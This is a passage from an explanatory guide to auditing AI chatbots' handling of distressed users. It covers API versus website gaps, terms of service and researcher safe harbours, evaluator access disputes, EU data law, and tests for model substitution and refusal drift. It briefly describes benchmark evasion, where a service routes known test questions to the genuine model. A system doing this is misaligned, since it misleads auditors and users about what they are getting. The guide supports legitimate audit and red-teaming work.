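If the group tests both routes and gets different results, it still won't know which part of the product caused the difference. The website's responses reflect all the layers between the user and the model, while the API leaves out some of those layers and may have its own filters.

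The replies that the researchers recorded as ChatGPT-4o's were better on the website than through the API, but the transcripts aren't enough to establish why. Some of the website replies may have come from GPT-5. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), ChatGPT's automatic switching for emotional conversations, which was already being tested in September 2025, could send single messages to GPT-5. That would help explain the difference, but so would a different system prompt or an extra filter.

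An auditor can't always find the combined effect of the layers by adding up their individual effects. As Neumann and Singh explain in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, layers can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another, and some act only when an earlier layer triggers them.

Suppose a chatbot's model names a source of help in 70 of 100 replies when it runs without the company's system prompt or safety filter. Adding only the prompt raises the count to 85, and adding only the filter, which rewrites some replies, raises it to 82. Adding both raises it to 88. The separate gains of 15 and 12 add up to 27, but the combined gain is 18 because the prompt and the filter mostly fix the same failures. The prompt's contribution therefore depends on the filter, since it adds 15 referrals without the filter and only six with it.

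Equal scores through the API and the chat interface can also mislead. If a system prompt adds ten referrals and a filter removes ten by replacing whole replies with a refusal, the two scores will match. Many chat users would still get different replies than they would through the API, and a later change to the system prompt or the filter would show up as a sudden jump in the gap between the scores.

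In their earlier workshop paper, Neumann and Singh point out that people inside the supply chain also often have only a partial view. The company that trains a model, the business that writes a system prompt and the user who sets preferences each see their own part. To separate the layers, an auditor would need to be able to switch them on and off, which neither the API nor the chat interface allows.

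### Measuring the gap with a paired subsample

The group can still find out how large the gap is for its own question. It should run the main test on the route its claim is about, and send a smaller sample of the same messages through the other route.

1. **Choose the main route.** For a claim about what Chatbot A's users see, this is the website. For a claim about what a business gets when it builds on A's model, it is the API. For a claim about the model itself, the API with a stated system prompt is the closest an outsider can usually get.
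2. **Pick the subsample at random, before seeing any results.** A subsample of messages that had already failed on the website would make the API look better than it is.
3. **Send each message by both routes at nearly the same time.** The group should use a new chat for each, match the model as closely as the documentation allows, and record the model names, plan, settings and time.
4. **Send each message more than once by each route.** This shows how often a route disagrees with itself, which is the baseline for judging how often the two routes disagree with each other.
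5. **Score the text alone, then everything the user sees.** The API can't show a banner, so the two counts may give different answers.

Suppose the group sends all 100 of its messages to Chatbot A by both routes. In the first run, the text of the replies gives these counts:

| | API reply names a source of help | API reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| Website reply names a source of help | 72 | 8 |
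| Website reply does not | 15 | 5 |

The website has 80 referrals and the API 87, so the gap is −7 points. To measure the uncertainty, the group gives each message a difference *d*, which is 1 if only the website made the referral, −1 if only the API did, and 0 if they agreed. The gap is the average of *d*, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d* divided by the square root of the number of messages. The standard deviation is 0.474, so the standard error is 0.047, or 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −16 to +2 points. The API may be better at naming help in its text, but the group can't rule out that the routes are equal.

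With several runs, *d* becomes the website's referral rate for that message minus the API's, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. If two API runs differ from each other on about 20 messages, most of the 23 disagreements between the website and the API are probably due to the random choice of words.

Counting the banner reverses the result. It appeared beside 15 of the 20 website replies that named no source of help, which raises the website's total to 95, against 87 for the API. The website then leads by 8 points, with an interval from about 1 to 15 if the API made a referral on 12 of those 15 messages. A company could reasonably object to an API-only audit here, although its model wrote no better replies on the website.

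Using the gap to correct API results would give the group a slightly less precise estimate than the website replies alone. If it sent 2,000 new messages through the cheap API and found a referral rate of 86%, it could subtract 7 points and estimate that 79% of website replies make a referral. Because the gap is itself uncertain, that estimate would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. The original 100 website replies give an estimate of 80%, with a standard error of 4.0 points.

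The correction helps only when the two routes usually give the same result for the same message. If they had differed on six messages instead of 23, the standard error of the corrected estimate would have been about 2.6 points, and the API run would have been worthwhile. The group should therefore run the paired subsample first, then decide whether a large API test could provide more information about the website.

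## Permission to test and freedom to publish

Before the research group can message Chatbot A on its website, somebody has to open an account and accept the provider's terms. Those terms affect how the group may collect replies and what the company can do if it objects to the test. Model C comes with a licence instead and needs no account.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover personal ChatGPT accounts outside Europe. (Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms, and business terms cover ChatGPT Enterprise and the API.) Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Claude.ai and individual subscriptions. The table shows how they affect an audit:

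| Step in the audit | ChatGPT, personal account | Claude.ai, personal account | Open-weight model, own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting replies by script | Prohibited | Prohibited unless Anthropic explicitly permits it | No provider involved |
| Registering as an invented person | Users must give accurate information | Users must give correct information and be at least 18 | No account |
| Trying to get past safeguards | Prohibited | Prohibited | Depends on the licence |
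| Keeping access | OpenAI can suspend or delete the account; users can appeal | Anthropic can suspend the account; users can appeal | The auditor has the file, but some licences can end |

The ban on scripts limits how much of a website an auditor can test. At two minutes per message, the group needs less than seven hours to type 100 messages into each of two chatbots. Running each message five times, as Wang and colleagues did, would take more than 33 hours.

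Both companies let software send requests through their APIs, so auditors who want large samples have a strong reason to use them. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested GPT-5 through its API, OpenAI objected that the API left out ChatGPT's safeguards. Without the company's permission, an auditor can't easily run a large test that follows the terms and avoids that objection.

OpenAI also restricts what API customers can do. The June 2025 version of its services agreement prohibits them from circumventing rate limits or bypassing safety measures, and its *Service terms* (2026) require them to follow the API's documentation. The group's distress messages don't try to bypass safety measures, but a test of whether a user can obtain dangerous details by claiming to be writing a novel might. Under its *Business terms*, customers may train a classifier on the replies but may not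 distribute it. If the group trained its own judge that way, other researchers might be unable to get a copy and check the scores.

One of Anthropic's clauses prohibits conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm of any type, "including reputational harms". Read literally, that could cover publishing an accurate finding that Claude left distressed users without a referral, which could worry even a careful auditor. Enforcing the clause against honest research would probably embarrass Anthropic more than the finding would, but the auditor still has to rely on the company's restraint. OpenAI is more welcoming in its *Sharing & publication policy*, which invites research publications about the API and asks researchers to report safety problems immediately.

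The terms also affect contamination, because both companies may train models on conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic may use conversations it flags for safety review even if the user has opted out. It seems likely to flag messages about suicide, so the group should keep some messages unused for any later test of Claude.

### Suspensions, lawsuits and licences

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how common the suspensions were or what prompted them. In the one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing work.

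A suspension can also bias a comparison. If Chatbot A's provider suspends the group's account after 60 messages, and the group began with the mildest ones, A's result will look better than it should. Sending the messages in random order makes the first 60 a reasonable sample of the full set.

Lawsuits are a more remote risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them to sue people who circumvent technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues warn that AI developers could use either law against researchers, though they note that applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to attacks on AI models is legally complicated.

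Researchers have some protection from prosecution. In 2020, in a case brought by Sandvig and other audit researchers, a federal district judge concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Neither prevents a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract. Anthropic's consumer terms also require users who break them to cover the company's losses, including lawyers' fees.

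The group can test Model C without most of these worries. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason so many researchers chose Meta's Llama models for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). But a licence can contain restrictions. According to the same paper, Llama 2's licence ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Olmo 3 uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict testing or publication. The group should save the licence with the model file, since the next version may have different terms. If it runs Model C through a hosting service, it will also have to follow the host's terms.

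### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed stated rules, such as respecting privacy and reporting flaws promptly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, unlike Meta and Anthropic, which were the sole judges under their existing protections for security researchers.

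People who misuse a model could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, so people who broke the rules would lose it even if they called themselves researchers. Universities or non-profits could also vet researchers in advance and give them API keys that the company could trace. This would work less well for an audit of a website, where the auditors want the company to treat them as ordinary users. A company that knows which accounts belong to researchers can treat them differently, deliberately or not.

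A 2025 follow-up by many of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focuses on how outsiders report flaws. It proposes standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect the people who report through them, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it concerns. This infrastructure would be useful for open-weight models, because a fault in Model C could affect every business that has built a chatbot on it.

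OpenAI has adopted part of the proposal. After reading a draft in 2024, it extended its safe harbour from security research to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. It has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that aren't security flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. The programme focuses on risks such as attackers hijacking AI agents, so a report of a missing helpline number may not qualify. OpenAI's policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities also excludes model behaviour, which the company asks people to report through other channels.

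These programmes do not give researchers general permission to audit. Neither OpenAI's current terms of use nor Anthropic's consumer terms exempt good-faith researchers from the rules on scripts and safeguards. The group could ask Chatbot A's provider for written permission, but that would alert the provider to the test. If the group does ask, it should not disclose the messages, dates or account names.

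### The dispute over evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the debate turned to evaluators working inside AI companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outsiders access comparable to that of a company's own risk teams, and the right to publish what they found. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he would welcome embedded evaluators.

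On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes the testing organisation METR, published a letter setting out conditions for evaluations. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter called for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and tools as internal assessors, unhindered access to the company's board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation. It also called for each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the signatories.

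Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed measures such as having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

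*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters report and includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that its previous evaluators had decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they got to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally removed confidential details and that evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts. Reuters' sources said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

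The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a competitor could learn a lot from someone with employee-level access. But another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a filter's exact rule for detecting suicidal users may be a trade secret, and it may also explain why the filter missed one.

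Companies can influence an evaluation before anyone writes a report by choosing the evaluator and sometimes paying for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture to embed evaluators, even though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Companies can also refuse to take part. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

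Working inside a company may also affect evaluators' judgment. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that sharing offices with staff was a recipe for "cultural capture". An outsider with a ChatGPT account sees far less of the system but doesn't need the company's approval to publish a report.

### How accurate reports can add up to a misleading record

Suppose evaluators write 100 accurate reports on closed chatbots, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable. The companies release every favourable report but withhold 24 of the unfavourable ones because they contain confidential details. The public sees 76 reports, of which only 16, or 21%, are unfavourable.

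If a share *u* of all reports are unfavourable, and companies release a share *r* of the unfavourable reports and all of the rest, the unfavourable share of published reports is *ur* / (*ur* + 1 − *u*). Here *u* and *r* are both 0.4, which gives 0.16 / 0.76, or 21%.

This can happen without bad faith. An evaluator who finds a failure may need to describe the part of the system that failed, so unfavourable reports are likely to contain more material that a company considers secret than favourable ones.

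Comparisons with open-weight models are the most distorted, because nobody has to approve reports about Model C. If evaluators wrote another 100 reports on open models with the same results, all 40 unfavourable ones could be published. Readers would see that 40% of the published reports on open models were unfavourable, compared with 21% for closed models, and might conclude that closed models were much safer.

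Cutting part of a report can have a similar effect. Chatbot A might refer users to help in 95% of short conversations but only 60% of long ones. If the company removes the second figure because the test revealed how the chatbot's memory works, the first figure is still true, but the report leaves out the main problem. A long delay can also make a report useless to people who were using the chatbot when the evaluators tested it.

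A public register that listed each evaluation before it began would make some of this visible. Readers of the 76 reports would know that 24 were missing, and could work out that the true share of unfavourable evaluations was between 16% and 40%. Marking the place and length of each cut would likewise show readers that text was missing, though they would still have to guess what the company had removed.

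Fear of losing an account can also distort the evidence, because researchers never run some tests. Longpre et al. heard in informal discussions with colleagues that researchers had an incentive to choose milder tests over ones that might offend a company. They acknowledge that the sample was not representative, and it did not include researchers who had given up entirely.

### Rights of access under EU law

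Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the information it has gathered from the provider is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act's timetable set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Article 92 gives the research group no right of access unless the Commission appoints it.

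The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, may be more useful to independent researchers. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It can designate services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November as the deadline for complying with the additional duties, but the Commission's notice gives January 2027, so researchers can't yet rely on those duties in December 2026.

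The designation may also not cover the conversations that matter to the group. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people use ChatGPT for ordinary chat, which need not involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question remains open.

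Article 40 of the Act offers researchers two kinds of data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to users' mental well-being. A study of how ChatGPT responds to distress might therefore qualify. But as *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) points out, researchers have to specify the data they want without fully knowing what the company holds.

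Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, explain that researchers outside the EU can also apply if they belong to a non-profit institution and study systemic risks to the EU, but companies may still screen them. The article may be of limited use for chatbots because a ChatGPT reply, unlike a public TikTok post, is normally visible only to the person who asked for it.

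### Whether the supplied data matches what users saw

Social media companies already supply data under Article 40(12), mainly through research APIs that approved researchers can query. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete these data were. They used an artificial account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election. Their software recorded over 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, including the hidden information sent to the browser. Through the research APIs, they could retrieve only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

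The APIs lacked a quarter of the posts from one platform and half from the other, but some of these may have disappeared from the platforms rather than been withheld by the companies. The researchers queried the APIs between March and June 2025, after they had finished collecting posts. By 4 March, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available on TikTok itself, which could account for nearly all of the gap there.

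The Instagram figure is close to the 50.65% of posts that came from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta had once used that threshold for full data access, but had lowered it to 1,000 in November 2024. A year later it lowered the threshold to 100, which by itself would exclude only 2.5% of the posts. The 50% figure may therefore be a poor measure of access to Instagram today.

The loss of deleted posts still matters because political posts disappeared at a higher rate. By 4 March, 54% of the political posts on TikTok remained online, compared with 79% of the others. Political posts made up 9.7% of what the account saw but would be only about 6.8% of the surviving posts. A researcher who relied on the later data would underestimate how much political material TikTok had shown.

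Much of the information attached to each post was also missing. The research APIs supplied 17% of the data fields for TikTok, according to a 2023 comparison by other researchers, and 42% for Instagram, based on only one post. Some of the missing fields appeared to record moderation decisions, so a researcher could not tell whether a platform had intervened.

Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their method conflicts with the platforms' research terms, which restrict both scraping and combining the supplied data with other sources, so anyone who followed those terms strictly could not have checked the data this way. The European Commission has fined X €120 million for giving researchers insufficient access, and has reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

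If OpenAI eventually supplies records of ChatGPT conversations, the group could check them on a small scale. It could send its 100 distress messages from test accounts, save everything on the screen, and then request the records for those accounts and dates. Suppose 80 of the conversations appear in the supplied data, and ChatGPT showed a helpline banner in 15 of the 20 missing ones. The data would then understate how often the banner appears. The group needs those missing conversations, but OpenAI might have removed them for good privacy reasons, since they concern suicide.

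## Checking which model answered and whether it has changed

Suppose the group tests Chatbot A in March and counts 95 referrals, then repeats the test in June and counts 80. A different model may have answered in June under the same product name, so the drop doesn't establish that the model tested in March got worse.

### Why a name does not identify a model

A product name usually refers to whatever version the provider is running that day. In summer 2025, for example, "deepseek-chat" in DeepSeek's API referred to a version of DeepSeek V3 dated March 2025. A provider can switch the name to a newer version without the customer changing anything, and OpenAI seems to have done this before ChatGPT-5's results reversed in autumn 2025. A provider can also route two messages sent on the same afternoon to different models.

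A snapshot, a dated version that the provider says it will not change, fixes the model's weights but not the filters around them. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5's API sometimes returned an error code instead of a reply, with a message that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons. The code was not in OpenAI's API documentation. If a provider made such a block stricter, refusals would rise even though the snapshot was the same.

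Providers also withdraw old versions. Escher and colleagues compared how three generations of GPT models answered someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager. They could run GPT-2, from 2019, because OpenAI had released its weights. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used a reply from the WildChat logs. Such an archive contains replies only to questions that people happened to ask.

Researchers who reach a model through a reseller may also get answers from a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the three shadow APIs. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (46%)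 failed a check of the model's identity. The three services were popular ones, so this rate may not hold for the other 14.

A seller may answer with a cheaper model to save money, or switch models when demand is high. Asking the chatbot for its name is a poor way to check which model answered. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave only their family and developer, and got details such as their size right less than 5% of the time. Many also gave a false name when the system prompt told them to.

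### A test that contained only prime numbers

An early study of ChatGPT shows how a repeated test can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

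Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability from a test in which all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases the models listed the necessary divisions and then answered without doing them.

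Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability *y* regardless of the number, and a share *s* of the test numbers are prime. Its accuracy is *sy* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *y*). If every number is prime, this equals *y*, so a change in the model's default answer looks like a collapse in ability. If half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% whatever *y* is. A balanced test would have shown that both versions were mostly guessing.

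The study's coding test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues submitted each reply unedited, so the test measured formatting as well as programming. Their broader conclusion, that the behaviour of a service can change a lot in three months, still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and note that such a change can break software that depends on the model.

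In the group's audit, a chatbot's behaviour matters more than its hidden ability, because a person in distress won't try five phrasings to get a phone number. But all 100 of the group's messages come from people in distress, which is the same mistake as testing whether a model can recognise primes by showing it only primes. A chatbot that added a helpline to every reply, even when asked for a recipe, would get a perfect score.

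The group should therefore add ordinary messages, such as "I've stopped seeing the point of my gym membership." If referrals rise from 80% to 95% on the distress messages and from 2% to 60% on the ordinary ones, Chatbot A has mainly become more likely to suggest helplines in general. The group should also keep every reply in full so that it can rescore the old ones if the format changes. In a talk later in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether such tests measure the model or just the prompt. Sending each message in a second wording would help answer that.

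### Comparing two samples of replies

Auditors can also test for a change without deciding which replies are good. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem: could two sets of replies have come from the same source? To check a company that hosts Model C, the group would take these steps:

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one.
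2. Run Model C on the group's own machine and collect about ten replies to each prompt. These are the reference sample.
3. Collect the same number from the hosting company, with the same temperature and length limit.
4. Calculate a distance between the two samples.
5. Mix all the replies together, divide them at random into two new samples, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this perhaps a thousand times.

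The last step is a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "ours" and "theirs" and recomputes the distance. If the two sources are the same, the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For one prompt it is

MMD = mean *k*(*p*, *p*′) + mean *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*p*, *q*)

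Here *p* and *p*′ are two different replies from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the service, and *k* measures how similar two replies are. For *k*, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both replies have the same token (a word or fragment of one). The MMD is large when replies are more similar to others from the same source than to those from the other source. With several prompts, the test compares only replies to the same prompt and averages the results.

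Suppose Model C replies "please call a helpline" and "please call a friend" on the group's machine, while the hosted version replies "please take a break" and "please take a walk". Two replies from the same source match in three word positions, and two from different sources match in two. The MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. The four replies can be divided into two pairs in two other ways, and both give −1. The real division has the largest distance, but that would happen one time in three even if the two versions were identical, so the *p*-value is 1/3. The group would need many more replies to conclude anything.

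In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so in a typical case it detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences included compressed weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated).

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's released weights at both of two common levels of precision. They flagged 11 (35%), and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say no company saw the results before publication.

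An endpoint can be flagged even when it runs the same model, because the company may have compressed the weights or applied the temperature setting incorrectly. The difference may also be unimportant, since the distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems.

The test is also sensitive to settings. In a later comparison by other researchers, it raised 29 false alarms in 30 trials in which the model was the same but the system prompt, temperature or added documents could differ from the reference. The test had correctly detected a change in the replies, but an auditor who took those alarms as proof of substitution would have accused honest companies. The group therefore can't use it to find out whether Chatbot A's website and API run the same model, because the website's hidden instructions alone could cause a difference.

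The test can also miss real changes. Cai and colleagues found that it detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for legitimate differences in how companies run a model by looking for single replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered only a tenth of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

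### Fingerprinting a model by what it knows

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by their recall of obscure facts. Most models know the boiling point of water, so that question can't distinguish them. If a fact is too obscure, the model gives a different guess each time. The method uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently and others often answer differently. GPT-5.4, for instance, repeatedly gave 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake the model always repeats can identify it just as well.

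Through the official API, the auditor asks the model to propose obscure numerical facts, questions it about them several times, and keeps the questions it answers consistently. The auditor then asks all of these questions again to see how often the model disagrees with its earlier answers, and then puts the same questions to the suspect service.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 224 questions and disagreed with itself on 1.3% of them, or about three. Since three is a small count, the method uses a cautious upper limit for the true rate, *p*₀, which here is about 4.4%. If the suspect service gives *k* different answers to *n* questions, the auditor calculates the probability of *k* or more differences when each has probability *p*₀:

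P(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*₀)

The auditor raises an alarm if this is below 5%. With 224 questions, an alarm requires at least 16 different answers, or about 7%. On two reseller platforms, 13.4% and 43.8% of this model's answers were different, well above that limit.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 models against one another. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It missed 13 of the 85 in which the replacement was in a higher price class, perhaps because a stronger model can reproduce many of the same facts. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, in 28 further checks in September 2026, or in 30 trials with varied system prompts, temperatures and added documents. One check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the initial collection of questions.

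Researchers examined 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven as inconsistent with the official API, including two close to the threshold. They do not claim to have proven that these endpoints substituted a different model.

The method's tolerance of different system prompts is useful to the group but also limits what it can detect. A company could rewrite Chatbot A's instructions and halve its referrals without changing its answers about boiling points. The method also has difficulty detecting when only some requests go to a different model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the substitute had to answer between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before the method detected it 95% of the time. If Chatbot A sends only distressed users to another model, a chemistry question will never reach that model.

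The same tolerance might let the group compare Chatbot A's website with its API. Fang and colleagues sent their questions to Claude and GPT models through coding assistants with long system prompts, and all four set-ups matched the official API, but they didn't test chat websites. The group could test Chatbot A's website with web search off, sending ten questions at a time. A match would make it more likely that the website and the API use the same model, which Wang and colleagues could not confirm in their comparison.

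### What the auditor can use as a reference

All these tests need a reference, which gives open-weight models a large advantage. The group can produce its own reference for Model C from the released file as often as it likes, but any reference for Chatbot A must come from its provider.

| Comparison | What a clear difference means | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A host's Model C with the group's own copy | The host isn't serving the released model in the same way | Small changes, or a substitute for a few requests |
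| A reseller's version of A's model with the provider's API | The reseller's service differs from the official one | Which model the official API was running |
| Chatbot A in June with Chatbot A in March | Its behaviour changed | Which model answered in either month |

If a provider had used a cheaper model than it advertised from the start, its replies in March and June could match perfectly. A test of a closed model can therefore show that the service changed, but not that it ever used the advertised model.

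A provider could also pass by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. This is a reason to write new questions and keep them private. These studies contain no evidence that the major developers evade benchmarks this way on their own services.

### Measuring refusals every two weeks

Auditors can learn a lot by repeating a test, even if they don't know which model is running. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to track what models refuse to repeat. Every two weeks, it sends each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to DeepSeek, with the instruction "repeat after me". The researchers kept the same version of each page so that later edits wouldn't affect the results.

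Overall refusal rates in summer 2025 were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the rates on some topics changed quickly. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had not announced either change.

The system sent each page only once per round, so a few chance refusals could move a topic by many points. GPT-5's rise on abortion came from just two pages. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards, and Dai and colleagues checked that increase by sending four pages 100 times each:

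| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals by GPT-4.1 in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 (the other 12 replies also failed to repeat the text) |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 had not refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular rounds, but it refused it in three-quarters of the reruns. One reply therefore can't establish how a model responds to a message. The unrelated control page makes a general fault in the test unlikely. But the reruns measure only how GPT-4.1 behaved after refusals rose, because there are no 100 runs from before the rise to compare them with. The evidence that refusals increased still comes from the single replies in earlier rounds.

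Dai and colleagues mention that Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but acknowledge that any link is speculation. In a study tracking hundreds of topics, some changes will coincide with news events by chance.

AI Watchman also tracks OpenAI's moderation filter separately from its models. The filter's refusals of Israel-related pages didn't rise along with GPT-4.1's, so a change in the filter probably doesn't explain GPT-4.1's increase. This comparison was possible only because OpenAI offers the filter through its own API.

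The researchers also changed their method during the study. From 15 August, when a model refused a page because of its length, they shortened the text and tried again. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, so its overall refusal rates before and after that date aren't comparable. But retrying could only lower the number of refusals, so it doesn't explain the rise in refusals on Israel.

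### A routine for logging and retesting

The group can combine these methods into a routine that one person could manage:

1. Save the conditions with every reply. The record should include the time, the website or API, the subscription, the country, the settings, the exact text sent, and the model name requested and returned. The group should keep the full reply, any error code and a screenshot. For Model C, it should also record the software version and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly differ if the file does.
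2. Write a fixed set of 60 probe questions and keep it private. Twenty could be obscure facts that Chatbot A answers consistently, 20 could be distress messages that aren't in the main test, and 20 could be ordinary messages.
3. Send the probes at the start, middle and end of the main test, and monthly after that. With the facts in two batches of ten, one round on the website takes 42 messages, or about an hour and a half by hand. The group should also run a round after any announced update.
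4. Send the same probes to Model C each time. Its file hasn't changed, so a shift in its results beyond chance points to a problem in the group's own software or scoring.
5. Set the threshold for an alarm in advance, and confirm each alarm with new replies. If the group tested weekly at the 5% level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second, independent test to agree would cut that to about 12%.
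6. Look at which probes changed. New answers to the obscure facts suggest a different model. If only the replies to distress messages changed, a new system prompt, filter, routing rule or round of training is more likely.

After a confirmed change, the group should report the results from before and after it separately. If Chatbot A made referrals for 48 of 50 messages before the change and 32 of 50 after it, the combined rate of 80% would be wrong for both versions.

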